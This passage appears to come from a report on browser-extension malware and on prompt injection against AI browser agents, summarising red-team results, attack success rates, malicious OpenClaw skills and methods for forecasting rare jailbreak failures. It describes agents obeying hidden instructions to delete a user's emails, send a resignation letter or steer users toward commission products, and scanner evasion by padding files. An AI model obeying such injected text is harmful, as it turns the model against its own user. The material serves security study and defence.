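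Waiting is less risky for an extension's owner than for an attacker with a secret flaw, because the owner doesn't depend on a flaw that someone else could find and fix. Some owners hardly wait. SecurityWeek describes an extension with a history of malicious behaviour that was active again in the Chrome store in 2026. A clean version went out between 20 and 31 July, and about two weeks later a new version added 21 lines of code. The added code opened an advertising link whenever the extension updated, which could earn the owner a commission. The security company Netskope thought the clean version was meant to build a trustworthy record.

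Even a thorough early test can be useless against this route, because the harmful code may not exist yet and testers can't read a person's intentions from a program. They can still check whether an extension can load new instructions from a server, which would allow its behavior to change later without an update. The five ShadyPanda extensions gained that ability only with the harmful update.

### Harmful code from another source

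Most developers use ready-made components, and a harmful component can affect every extension that includes it. In July 2026, Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, an extension with more than 1.6 million downloads. SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026) reports that researchers at Stripe OLT found a hidden spyware kit in version 7.0.18. The kit could collect the names of websites users visited, encrypt them and send them to a server once a day. It is unclear how the kit got into the extension. The researchers attributed it, with low confidence, to a Chinese-speaking attacker, but a developer can also include such a kit knowingly.

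The data collection was switched off by default, so someone who installed version 7.0.18 and watched its network traffic might have seen no sign of it, but reading the code would have revealed the encryption key and the upload schedule. A careful enough test of this version could have caught the problem before it caused the harm it was built for. A test of a version without the data collection kit could only have produced a list of components to watch.

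Hsu and colleagues give another example of code that can cause harm later. They found two extensions with identical code, one of which Google had removed as malware. The harmful part could not run in the other extension, which lacked two of the required permissions, but adding two words to the manifest could have activated it.

Old code libraries can be dangerous even when nobody has tampered with them. About a third of the extensions that Hsu and colleagues examined used libraries with publicly known flaws, and these extensions had almost 500 million users. An early test can easily detect such flaws by comparing an extension's libraries with a public list. But the list keeps growing, and 60% of the extensions in the store had never received an update.

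### How much the store catches

Google checks extensions before it publishes them. *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) reports that over three years Google detected 9,523 malicious extensions, almost 10% of everything developers submitted, and removed half of them within 25 minutes of their creation. Fewer than 100 of the malicious extensions, about 1%, escaped immediate detection, but those reached more than 50 million users, an average of at least 500,000 each.

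Hsu and colleagues, who studied the store from July 2020 to 2023, found a much worse problem. Google removed 10,426 extensions for malware in that time. It removed them an average of 380 days after their last update, and one had gone 3,105 days without an update when Google found malware in it. Extensions with malware had 280 million users, those that broke store policies had 63 million, and those with known flaws had 3 million, for a total of 346 million. This total counts a person once for each such extension they had, so the number of people affected was lower.

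Hsu and colleagues based their 380-day average on an archive that visits the store once a day, so it would miss most extensions that disappeared within minutes. Their sample therefore consists mainly of malware that had already passed the first checks, while Jagpal and colleagues also counted malware that was caught early. The two studies are compatible if the store stops most malware almost at once and takes a very long time to find the rest. The 380-day average does not necessarily mean that Google's screening had become thousands of times slower.

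Attackers have adapted to the checks. An extension that asks for access to every website gets a closer review, and Hsu and colleagues suspect that this is why many malicious extensions name a long list of Google sites instead. A quarter of the malicious extensions listed at least 198 addresses, while most harmless ones listed only one. Google's newer extension format forbids extensions from downloading outside code, but the Superior attackers avoided this by inserting their code into the web pages users visited.

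Stores also fail to act on each other's discoveries. Chaudhry and colleagues found 11 malicious extensions, with almost 134,000 users, that stayed in Microsoft's store for an average of 551 days after Google removed the Chrome versions. When the researchers reported seven that were still available in December 2025, Microsoft confirmed and removed five within a day.

### Detectors that stop working

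Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues (2025), in *It’s not Easy*, tried to automate the search for malicious extensions. They trained three programs, one using the extensions' code, one using other details such as permissions and file sizes, and one using both. The data came from 7,140 extensions that Google had removed as malware and 63,598 that were probably harmless. The researchers trained the programs on a random 80% of these extensions and tested them on the rest. All three classified about 98% of the test extensions correctly.

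The researchers then ran the programs on 35,462 extensions that developers had published or updated in 2023. All three flagged 1,131 of these as malicious. Google had already removed 28 of them for malware by the time the researchers began checking by hand. The researchers examined 200 of the rest and found 40 that were definitely malicious, with 11 million users in total. The other 160 were false alarms or could not be confirmed.

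False alarms would be a problem even if the laboratory results held up. The best program caught 95.4% of malware and wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless extensions. If 1,000 out of 100,000 extensions were malicious, it would catch 954 of them and raise about 1,280 false alarms, so more than half its warnings would be wrong.

But the results did not hold up. When Rosenzweig and colleagues removed all 2023 malware from the training data, the programs missed 4 to 6% of older malware but 54 to 79% of the malware from 2023. The researchers also trained the combined program on all data from before a given year and tested it on that year. It performed fairly steadily for 2019 and 2020, but for 2021 and 2022 it caught only about half the malware.

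Attackers changing their methods could explain the drop in detector performance, but so could an overly easy first test. Hsu and colleagues found groups of hundreds of nearly identical malicious extensions, including two groups of 863. If an 80:20 split puts copies of the same extension in both the training and test sets, a detector can score well by recognising copies. Google also stopped accepting new extensions in the old format in January 2022, which changed how honest developers wrote their code too. So the drop, though real, doesn't measure how quickly attackers adapt.

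Commercial tools did even worse. The researchers submitted the 7,140 known malicious extensions to VirusTotal, a service that combines more than 70 security products. It missed 97.6% of them, counting an extension as detected only if at least two products flagged it. In *Identifying Malicious Browser Extensions Using Feature Engineering*, ExtensionAuditor, which makes extension-checking software, reports that its detector catches 97% of malicious extensions overall but only 71% of those between 90 and 365 days old. This weakness bears more directly on takeovers.

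Examining what changed in an extension may be a better way to detect a takeover. Pantelaios, Nikiforakis and Kapravelos, in *You’ve Changed*, collected 922,684 extension versions over six years. They looked for unusual user ratings and then isolated the code that had turned a harmless extension into a malicious one. The first step relies on users to notice and complain, which may be too much to expect, since Hsu and colleagues found that 52% of malicious extensions had no ratings and the rest had a median score of almost 5 out of 5. Olsson (2026), in *Time Is of the Essence*, instead groups extensions that receive updates at similar times. This can link the extensions in one campaign even when their code and web addresses differ, but it needs several extensions to compare.

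### Do attackers prefer large extensions?

The cases with known sizes vary enormously.

| Extension | Users | Route |
|---|---|---|
| ShotBird | 800 | New owner, January 2025 |
| QuickLens | 7,000 | New owner, February 2026 |
| Enable Right Click & Copy | 80,000 in two stores | Acquired by attackers |
| Five ShadyPanda extensions | 60,000 each on average | Same group throughout |
| Save image as Type | More than 1 million | New owner, November 2025 |
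| ModHeader | 1.6 million downloads | Hidden component |

The browser extension Save image as Type replaced other people's sales commissions with its owner's. longform.social reports that it may have been compromised before the month it officially changed owners, so the date it became harmful is uncertain.

Even the smaller cases involved extensions that were large by the store's standards. Hsu and colleagues found that 64% of extensions have fewer than 100 users and another 18% have between 100 and 1,000, so QuickLens had more users than at least four-fifths of the extensions in the store. But the known cases are a poor sample, because security companies look hardest at popular extensions and journalists prefer stories with millions of victims. If someone took over an extension with 15 users, probably nobody would report it.

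The totals for malware as a whole also suggest that larger extensions were more likely to be malicious. Malicious extensions had an average of 27,000 users, compared with 11,000 for harmless ones. A quarter of the malicious extensions had more than 5,000 users, while only about 8% of harmless ones did, judging by the store's size distribution. About 13% of extensions with more than 5,000 users were therefore malware, versus about 4% of smaller ones. These estimates are rough because the published size ranges don't have a boundary at 5,000.

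This threefold difference does not show that large extensions are three times as likely to be taken over, because Hsu and colleagues counted users when Google removed each extension. Harmful extensions that avoided detection had time to grow before then. The fewer than 100 extensions in Google's early study may have reached 50 million people for the same reason. Attackers may also advertise their own extensions or inflate the user counts to make the extensions look trustworthy.

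Chaudhry and colleagues provide a more direct, though still imperfect, test of whether a new owner is dangerous. Of 1,175 extensions that Google removed for malware, 235 (20%) had changed the developer's name between June 2022 and March 2025, compared with 11% of all extensions. Extensions with a new developer name were twice as likely as the rest to turn out to be malware, but the rates were only about 1.0% and 0.5%. Many of the name changes were probably ordinary rebrandings, and some malicious developers may have changed their names to avoid recognition without selling anything. The true malware rates are likely to be higher, because the store gives no reason for 72% of removals.

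A proper test would take all the extensions that changed owner, group them by how many users they had that day, and compare how many in each group turned harmful within a year. Neither study reports the figures needed for this. The evidence is consistent with attackers preferring larger extensions, but it can't show whether the risk rises steadily with size, jumps at some minimum size, or mostly reflects the greater attention that popular extensions receive.

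### Small extensions and harm from the first day

ShotBird is the hardest case to explain by size. At 20 cents per user, its 800 users would have been worth $160. But if one user in 200 had $5,000 in cryptocurrency that the attackers could steal, they would have been worth $20,000. ShotBird also had a Featured badge, which would help a buyer who wanted more users before attacking. Someone who looked only at the user count would miss both reasons an attacker might want a small extension.

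Many malicious extensions were probably harmful from the start. Of the 1,175 that Chaudhry and colleagues followed, 534 received no update during the study, so they could not have turned harmful through an update in that time, though some may have done so earlier or received new instructions from a server. DomainTools' *Hidden Threats of Dual-Function Malware Found in Chrome Extensions* (2025) describes an attacker who had been producing extensions since about February 2024 that generally worked as advertised while sending user data to the attacker's servers. The attacker built fake websites to attract users. Socket has linked this activity to Superior, so the same people may have used both methods.

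An early test can reveal a lot about an extension that is harmful from the start, because the harmful code is already there and someone who inspects it or watches the network traffic has a fair chance of finding it. The test would be least informative for an extension that became harmful only after it was sold or stolen, because its early users really were safe.

Criminals can also reach many people with a lot of smaller extensions instead of one large one. Hsu and colleagues found 30 developers with more than 100 malicious extensions each, and Google had removed 1,041 from one developer. In October 2026, researchers reported 319 Chrome extensions that sent users' searches through the operators' servers to earn money. *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic* (Ofonagoro, 2026) gives a total of 13.4 million installs, or about 42,000 per extension.

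An extension's user count alone is a weak guide to whether it is worth attacking. At 20 cents per user, one extension with 500 users would bring in $100, which would hardly pay for a day's work. A hundred such extensions would bring in $10,000, and if the same code works in all of them, the attacker has to write it only once.

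## What pilots of AI browser agents found and could not test

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension too, but it has a weakness that wallpaper and grammar-checking extensions don't. A stranger with no access to its code or its developer's account can try to give it instructions by writing them on a web page it will read.

The language model behind a browser agent receives its maker's rules, the user's request and the contents of the page as one long text. It cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material it should only work on. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content that an AI system reads, hoping to make the system act against its user.

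An attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or shared document, often hidden from people, for example as white text on a white background. When the user asks the agent for something ordinary, like drafting replies to new messages, the agent opens the attacker's email too. If it treats the attacker's instructions as an order, it acts in the user's own browser, which is already signed in to email and work systems, so the attacker needs neither a password nor a browser flaw. In one of Anthropic's tests, an email disguised as an employer's security notice asked for the mailbox to be cleared out, and Claude deleted the user's emails without checking with anyone.

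A page with hidden instructions costs an attacker the same to publish whether ten agents read it or ten million, so the attack can scale. But the page earns the attacker nothing until it reaches agents whose users have something worth stealing.

### A thousand trusted users

Anthropic began piloting Claude for Chrome in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025). In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic asked for trusted testers whose computers held nothing safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It blocked Claude from financial websites, among others, and advised users not to use it on legal or medical ones. These sensible precautions also removed much of what a thief would have wanted.

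Before the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. The safeguards included better standing instructions for the model and early versions of classifiers, which are programs that look for suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data. All the tests used an experimental autonomous mode. By default, Claude asked the user before it bought something, published something or shared personal data.

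On a smaller set of four browser-specific attack types, such as form fields that only an agent can see, the safeguards cut the attack success rate from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts. It could be as low as 14, since five successes in 14 attempts is 35.7%, and 14 attempts without a success would still leave an upper bound of 19% on the true rate.

In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". He acknowledged that the default settings kept the user much more involved, but he didn't think it was reasonable to expect ordinary users to make good security decisions.

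Anthropic's tests had already found a lot, but the company said it ran a pilot because internal testing can't reproduce the requests people make, the websites they visit and the way malicious content appears in practice. It also hoped to find new attack patterns that its controlled tests lacked. A pilot with a thousand users can show a company a lot about requests and websites within a few weeks, but it can show new attacks only if someone attacks those users.

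### One model, two very different results

In November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on the Max plan and published new test results. The attacker was now a program that tried and combined many techniques known to work, with 100 attempts in each test environment. Without extra safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks that Claude Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded. The rate was 7.6% with the safeguards from the start of the pilot and 1.4% with improved ones. Three older or smaller models ended up between 1.9% and 2.4%. Anthropic warned that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk.

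Each of these figures comes from 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. At 100 attempts per environment, those attempts may cover only about 30 environments, so the results are less certain than the number of attempts suggests.

After the pilot, Anthropic released the agent on all paid plans in 2026 under the name Claude in Chrome. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports new results from a test that the company first developed around the time of the pilot. No attack in the test succeeded against three newer models, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, even without extra safeguards. Anthropic retired the test because it could no longer show which new model was safer.

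The replacement uses stronger attacks from professional red teams. Opus 4.5 failed against these attacks 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. Anthropic had published a failure rate of 1.4% that month for the same model with its improved safeguards.

The factor of twelve is approximate, because the attacks were not the only thing that changed between the two tests. Opus 4.5 ran without "extended thinking", in which a model reasons at length before it answers, in November 2025 and with it in 2026. The program that first judged whether attacks succeeded was no longer available, so Anthropic used a more capable one and checked the successful attacks by hand. (Anthropic reports these two changes in its notes on the rerun of the old test, but the new test presumably used the same settings.) The new judging produces fewer false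 alarms, which should lower the measured rate, so it can't explain the rise. Extended thinking could have moved the rate either way. Anthropic also doesn't say how many attacks the new test contains, or which model the red teams were trying to beat when they wrote them.

It is safer to compare results with and without safeguards in the same test, because the judging and the thinking settings should affect both.

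| Test | Safeguards | Rate without them | Rate with them | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 cases | August 2025 | 23.6% | 11.2% | 53% |
| November 2025, automated attacker, Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 5% |
| November 2025, automated attacker, Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 8.0% | 1.4% | 83% |
| 2026, professional red teams, Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 17.6% | 16.7% | 5% |

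Twice, a set of safeguards did well in the test that Anthropic published with it, then prevented only about one in 20 of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in the next test. The first case is weaker because the August figures may belong to a different model. The August safeguards also did better with an older model, Sonnet 4, cutting its attack success rate in November from 13.8% to 10.7%.

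Safeguards probably do worse on harder tests for two reasons. People build safeguards against the attacks they know about, so the safeguards work best on those. People who write a harder test look for attacks that get past existing safeguards, so those safeguards will almost inevitably look poor in it. Real attackers choose their methods in the same way, because those who study the defences have no use for attacks the defences already stop.

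Changes in the set-up have less effect on the comparison for Opus 5. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, without extra safeguards in either case, its failure rate was 0% on the old attacks and 3.8% on the new ones. Its perfect score on the old test therefore didn't mean that it could resist prompt injection in general.

With current safeguards, no attack in the new test succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. Part of the large improvement over Opus 4.5 may come from familiarity with the attacks, because Anthropic trains its models on a growing library of attacks, some from outside red teams, and doesn't say whether it kept the test's attacks out of that library. But one current safeguard, unlike the earlier ones, compares each action Claude is about to take with what the user asked for, and blocks the action if they don't match.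 This check doesn't depend on recognising the wording of an attack, so it may work better against new attacks than a filter for suspicious text.

### What the pilot added

In the formula from the first section, incidents per user-day are a × s, where a is the number of attacks per user-day and s is the chance that an attack succeeds. Every figure in the table estimates s for some set of attacks. Only real use can reveal a, and Anthropic published no estimate of it. The release post gives no count of attacks on pilot users, successful or not.

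Anthropic lists "real-world monitoring" as one source of its attack library, alongside its automated attackers and outside red teams. Some of the attacks found through monitoring may have come from the pilot, or they may all have come later or from other products. The company may also know more than it has published, and it would have good reason not to tell attackers which attempts it had noticed.

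Anthropic cited test results both times it gave more people access. In November 2025, it wrote that improved robustness had informed its decision to expand, and in 2026 it wrote that its defences gave it the confidence for a general release. It could have run all of those tests without outside users. The pilot presumably helped in other ways, such as showing which tasks people gave Claude and how often a safeguard interrupted harmless work.

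The product also changed between the pilot and the general release. Pilot users normally approved risky actions themselves, but in the released version Claude approves actions it judges safe unless the user turns this off. So even if Anthropic had published a spotless record from the pilot, much of that record would have depended on users' judgment as well as Claude's. If an attack failed in 2025 because someone read a confirmation box, a classifier might now be the only check against it.

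### OpenAI's browser agent

OpenAI released an AI browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. Its agent mode can click and type in the user's browser much as the user would. At the launch, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described systems for detecting and blocking attack campaigns quickly. According to Fortune (2025), he also cited a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's accounts, and a "Watch Mode" that keeps the user alert on sensitive sites. Several people soon posted prompt injections that worked. One person had hidden a command behind a web page's buttons, and the command replaced the contents of the user's clipboard.

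These early attackers seem to have been curious people drawn by Atlas's fame, like the hackers who broke into Macs at Pwn2Own.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a language model that the company had trained to attack its agent. The model proposes an injection, and a simulator shows it how the agent would respond, including the agent's private reasoning. The model can use this to revise the injection several times before settling on a final version. Reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, then strengthens the strategies that worked.

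The automated attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter.

The attacker also found a new class of attack, and OpenAI released a security update in response. Some of the attacker's methods had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. Atlas had been public for about two months by then, at a scale far beyond a 1,000-user pilot. OpenAI presents the discovery as coming before such attacks appeared in the wild, so real use had apparently not revealed the weakness.

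Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks, while OpenAI's automated attacker found some that its human testers had missed. Both findings can be true, since people and programs probably miss different attacks, and either would be a reason to use human and automated testers together.

OpenAI published no success rate to compare with Anthropic's. It did write that the agent becomes "a higher-value target" as it helps its users more. The value of each victim, v, can grow this way even without new users if people start to trust an agent with their banking or their company's files. OpenAI also wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

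### Attackers with a reason to try

Public contests, like bug bounties, can attract attackers to a product that has few or no users. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) organised the largest such contest up to mid-2025, which they describe in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Participants submitted 1.8 million prompt injections against 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 made an agent break its rules, for example by giving access to private data or carrying out a forbidden financial transaction.

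That is about 3.3% of attempts, but an attacker can usually try again. If every attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 29% in ten attempts and 97% in 100. Zou and colleagues found something similar when they tried a selection of strong attacks from the contest on 19 models. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

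Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, which reduces the upfront work needed to attack a new agent. Larger or more capable models were not much more robust. The contest predates the models that did best in Anthropic's 2026 tests, so this may no longer be true.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the effect of new attacks more directly. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces and other settings where an agent handles email, travel, chat and banking. The strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teams from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks for this model. They developed them on some of the office tasks and tested them on others, so that they couldn't fit the attacks to the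 test. The best of these attacks succeeded 81% of the time.

The model was the same, so the rise from 11% to 81% came entirely from the attackers' effort. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the red teams had not designed them for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from October 2024, so neither figure is strong evidence about current models, but the gap between them is a much clearer example of what happened to Opus 4.5.

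CAISI also tried attacks 25 times each instead of once, using five malicious tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to an untrusted address to running a harmful program. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If all the attempts had been independent, each with a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would practically always have worked. The average reached only 80% because the tasks differed and some attacks kept failing when repeated. A company therefore can't work out the effect of repetition from a single average.

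In another demonstration, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, attacked coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI. When asked to check unfamiliar code for security problems, the agents followed instructions hidden in the code and ran a harmful program on the user's computer. Milanov and Khlaaf argue that nobody can fix this in the model itself, because current models can't separate instructions from data. One working attack proves that the defences can fail, but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed or that no future design will stop them. Anthropic's results of 0% don't refute the argument, since they apply only to the attacks in the test.

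### Prompt injection on the open web

By early 2026, testers had shown many times that browser agents could be tricked. To see whether criminals had started doing this, Khodayari et al. (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched for hidden instructions in 1.2 billion web addresses that a public archive had collected in October 2025. They looked for almost 4,000 typical phrases and then checked the matches, many of which came from articles about prompt injection. Including some found through two other search services, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

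Few of these injections were meant to steal anything. The largest group, 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. Another 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were meant to reveal whether a visitor was a bot. About 1,500 promoted a product, a website or a job candidate. Only 13, on ten pages, were meant to extract secret information. In the archive, four-fifths of the injections came from the websites' own operators, many of whom were presumably more bothered by AI crawlers than interested in stealing money.

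For a rough estimate of what a pilot would have encountered, suppose 1,000 users each have the agent read 20 pages a day for 90 days, or 1.8 million pages in total. The archive had injections on 9,676 of its 1.2 billion pages, or about eight per million, so the agent would read about 15 pages with injections. Only ten pages in the archive tried to extract secrets, so the expected number in the pilot is 0.015. A pilot of this size would have to run for about 16 years to expect one.

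People don't visit pages at random, and popular sites had fewer injections than obscure ones, so the true number could be lower. It could also be much higher, because the archive contains no emails and little from behind login pages, where an agent with access to its user's accounts would be most exposed. A search for known phrases also misses disguised injections and most of those in other languages. A careful attacker would also show the instructions only to AI agents, not to an archive's crawler.

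Khodayari and colleagues also tried 100 of the injections on 13 models, in four page formats, by asking each model to summarise the page. Small models obeyed up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. Commercial models such as OpenAI's obeyed 0.6% of the time across all formats. Summarising a page is much easier than acting in a browser, and the people who wrote most of these injections weren't trying to take over a browser agent, so these rates can't be used in place of a red team's results.

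There is little sign that the injections followed the growth of browser agents. Khodayari and colleagues took pages that had injections in October 2025 and looked for them in an archive from a year earlier. Of the pages they found, 66% already had an injection then, ten months before the pilot of Claude for Chrome began. But because they looked back only at pages that still had injections, they can't tell how many other injections had disappeared, or whether the total was rising.

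Google repeated a similar search on several versions of the same archive and found that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, the number would triple in a year. But Google doesn't publish the counts, so the increase could be only a handful of pages. Most of the malicious examples looked like experiments or pranks, and attackers weren't yet making much use of the better methods researchers had published in 2025.

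Google says this is because prompt injection used to be difficult, and agents that fell for it often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions properly. It expects more attacks as agents become more capable, and so more valuable as targets, and as AI makes attacks easier to prepare. A second company, Forcepoint, didn't find sophisticated coordinated campaigns either. But Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* quotes Forcepoint's researchers as seeing signs of "organized tooling", because the same templates appeared on several websites.

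### OpenClaw's first week of fame

Criminals were much quicker to target OpenClaw, a free AI agent that runs on the user's own computer and can handle email, calendars and files. A developer first released it under another name in November 2025, and few people noticed. In late January 2026, a post on a technology news site made it famous. According to *Agents Unleashed*, OpenClaw attracted two million visitors and millions of installations within a few days.

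OpenClaw's users can add "skills" from a store called ClawHub. A skill is a set of written instructions for the agent, often with some code. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 malicious skills that had appeared between 27 January and 1 February. Koi Security then examined all 2,857 skills in the store and counted 341 malicious ones, 335 of which seemed to belong to a single campaign. SC Media notes that Koi's researcher did this with the help of his own OpenClaw agent.

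The attackers gave their skills names that resembled popular ones and inflated the download counts. Victims ended up with information-stealing malware like the kind that had become common on the Mac. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that a publisher needed only a text file and an account more than a week old, so each attempt required little beyond the time to prepare it.

With OpenClaw, attacks did follow a surge in users within days. Popular software in the honeymoon study typically went more than three months before its first public flaw. OpenClaw's attackers could upload existing malware to a store that hardly checked submissions, so they didn't need to find a flaw or study how the agent's model reasoned. The users and the publicity arrived in the same week, so nobody can tell which attracted the attackers. Since nobody seems to have audited the store before late January,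 earlier malicious skills could have gone unnoticed.

The number of malicious skills did not keep growing with the store.

| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, about 1 February | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Bitdefender, later scan | More than 10,700 | More than 824 | 8% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 20 April | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |

The second row comes from *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, and the third from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*. Between the first count and the last, the store grew 23-fold, while the number of malicious skills less than doubled. Many honest developers joined, and ClawHub began to screen skills in February. The three counts also used different methods, which matters a great deal. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a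 comparison of three scanners on 67,453 skills. Only one of the three had flagged more than 80% of the skills that any of them marked as malicious, and all three had flagged just 0.69%.

The number of malicious skills also overstates the number of attackers. Zhao and colleagues traced 354 of their 627 malicious skills to one publisher and 198 to another, leaving 75 from everyone else. In a separate count, the Chinese security company Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, including 677 to one account. A few people uploading hundreds of near-copies can change the total more than a doubling of the store's users would. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 skills were still identifiable in the store's records, and none of them came from the two biggest publishers.

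None of these studies counts victims, so the harm could have grown while the number of malicious skills stayed the same. A skill that 50 people installed in February counts the same as one that 50,000 people installed in May.

Some attackers adapted to the screening. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the store had not blocked. One contained 22 megabytes of padding, apparently because many scanners skip very large files. Another posed as a financial adviser and made the agent recommend products that earned its publisher a commission. A third had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency to launch a new coin, which the operator had already bought at the lowest price.

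Other attackers hardly changed anything. A server from the first wave was still supplying malware to new skills more than three months after researchers had exposed it, as one would expect if attackers keep using a method for as long as it works. Most of the known attacks on OpenClaw's users in those months relied on ordinary data-stealing malware in a poorly guarded skill store. A test like Anthropic's would not have covered that route, however strong its attacks were, because it measures how often an agent obeys hidden text on a web page.

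## Forecasting attacks at full scale from small samples

Once a company has seen some attacks, from criminals or its own red team, it can try to calculate what would happen with many more. The calculation applies the success rate from a small number of attacks to a large number, so the company still has to guess how many attacks to expect.

### One success in N attempts

By the same reasoning as for a clean pilot, if each of N independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

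1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Let p be 1 in 100,000.

| Attempts | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 million | 10 | 99.995% |

In a pilot with 1,000 attacks, almost certainly none would succeed, but in a full release with a million, at least one almost certainly would. How much this matters depends on the damage a successful attack does. Ten victims among 10 million users may be tolerable, but even one success is too many if it lets the attacker publish updates.

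In practice the company doesn't know p. After 1,000 failed attacks, p could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, which would mean 3,000 successes in a million attempts. To be 95% confident that a million attempts have less than a 5% chance of producing any success, the company would need to see about 58 million attempts fail without a single success, far more than the million it wants to forecast.

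The formula also gives every attempt the same chance of success, although some targets are much harder than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a beta distribution to let the success rate vary from one harmful request to another. The paper studies jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a language model to do something its maker trained it to refuse. When the number of attempts per request, N, is large, the share of requests that still haven't worked shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where α describes how many very hard requests there are.

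In one simulation by Feng and colleagues, α is 0.4 and an average attempt succeeds 9% of the time. If every request had that 9% chance, almost all would succeed at least once in 100 attempts. Because the chance varies between requests, 26% have still not succeeded after 100 attempts, and 11% have not after 1,000. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method.

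They also found that the attack most likely to succeed in one attempt may not be the most likely to succeed over many. Against one OpenAI model, an attack that made small random changes to the prompt was initially less successful than a more sophisticated one but overtook it by the fifteenth attempt. A company that tries each attack only once could therefore worry about the wrong one. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted numbers may change if the requests or the attack method change.

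### The worst query in a large deployment

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict failures that nobody has seen yet. A language model chooses its words partly by chance, so a query that it refuses almost every time may still work once in 10,000 tries. The paper calls a query's chance of working its elicitation probability. Researchers can estimate this probability by repeating the query many times. For one exact answer, they can also calculate it from the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word.

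Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n reaches, which serves as a forecast of the worst query in a deployment of n queries. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

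ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score to expect from the worst of n queries,

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a,

and converting back gives Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))). (The paper prints the opposite sign for b in the solution, which doesn't follow from the line before it.)

Every tenfold increase in queries therefore multiplies −ln Q by the same factor, which is two-thirds in the invented example below. The first two rows come from a sample of 1,000 queries, and the others are forecasts.

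| Queries | Chance that the worst one works on a given try |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |

If the company had run each of its 1,000 queries once, it would almost certainly have seen no failures and had nothing to extrapolate from.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against larger sets. The table compares their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

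| Forecast | Highest ten scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a danger level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, one answer per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

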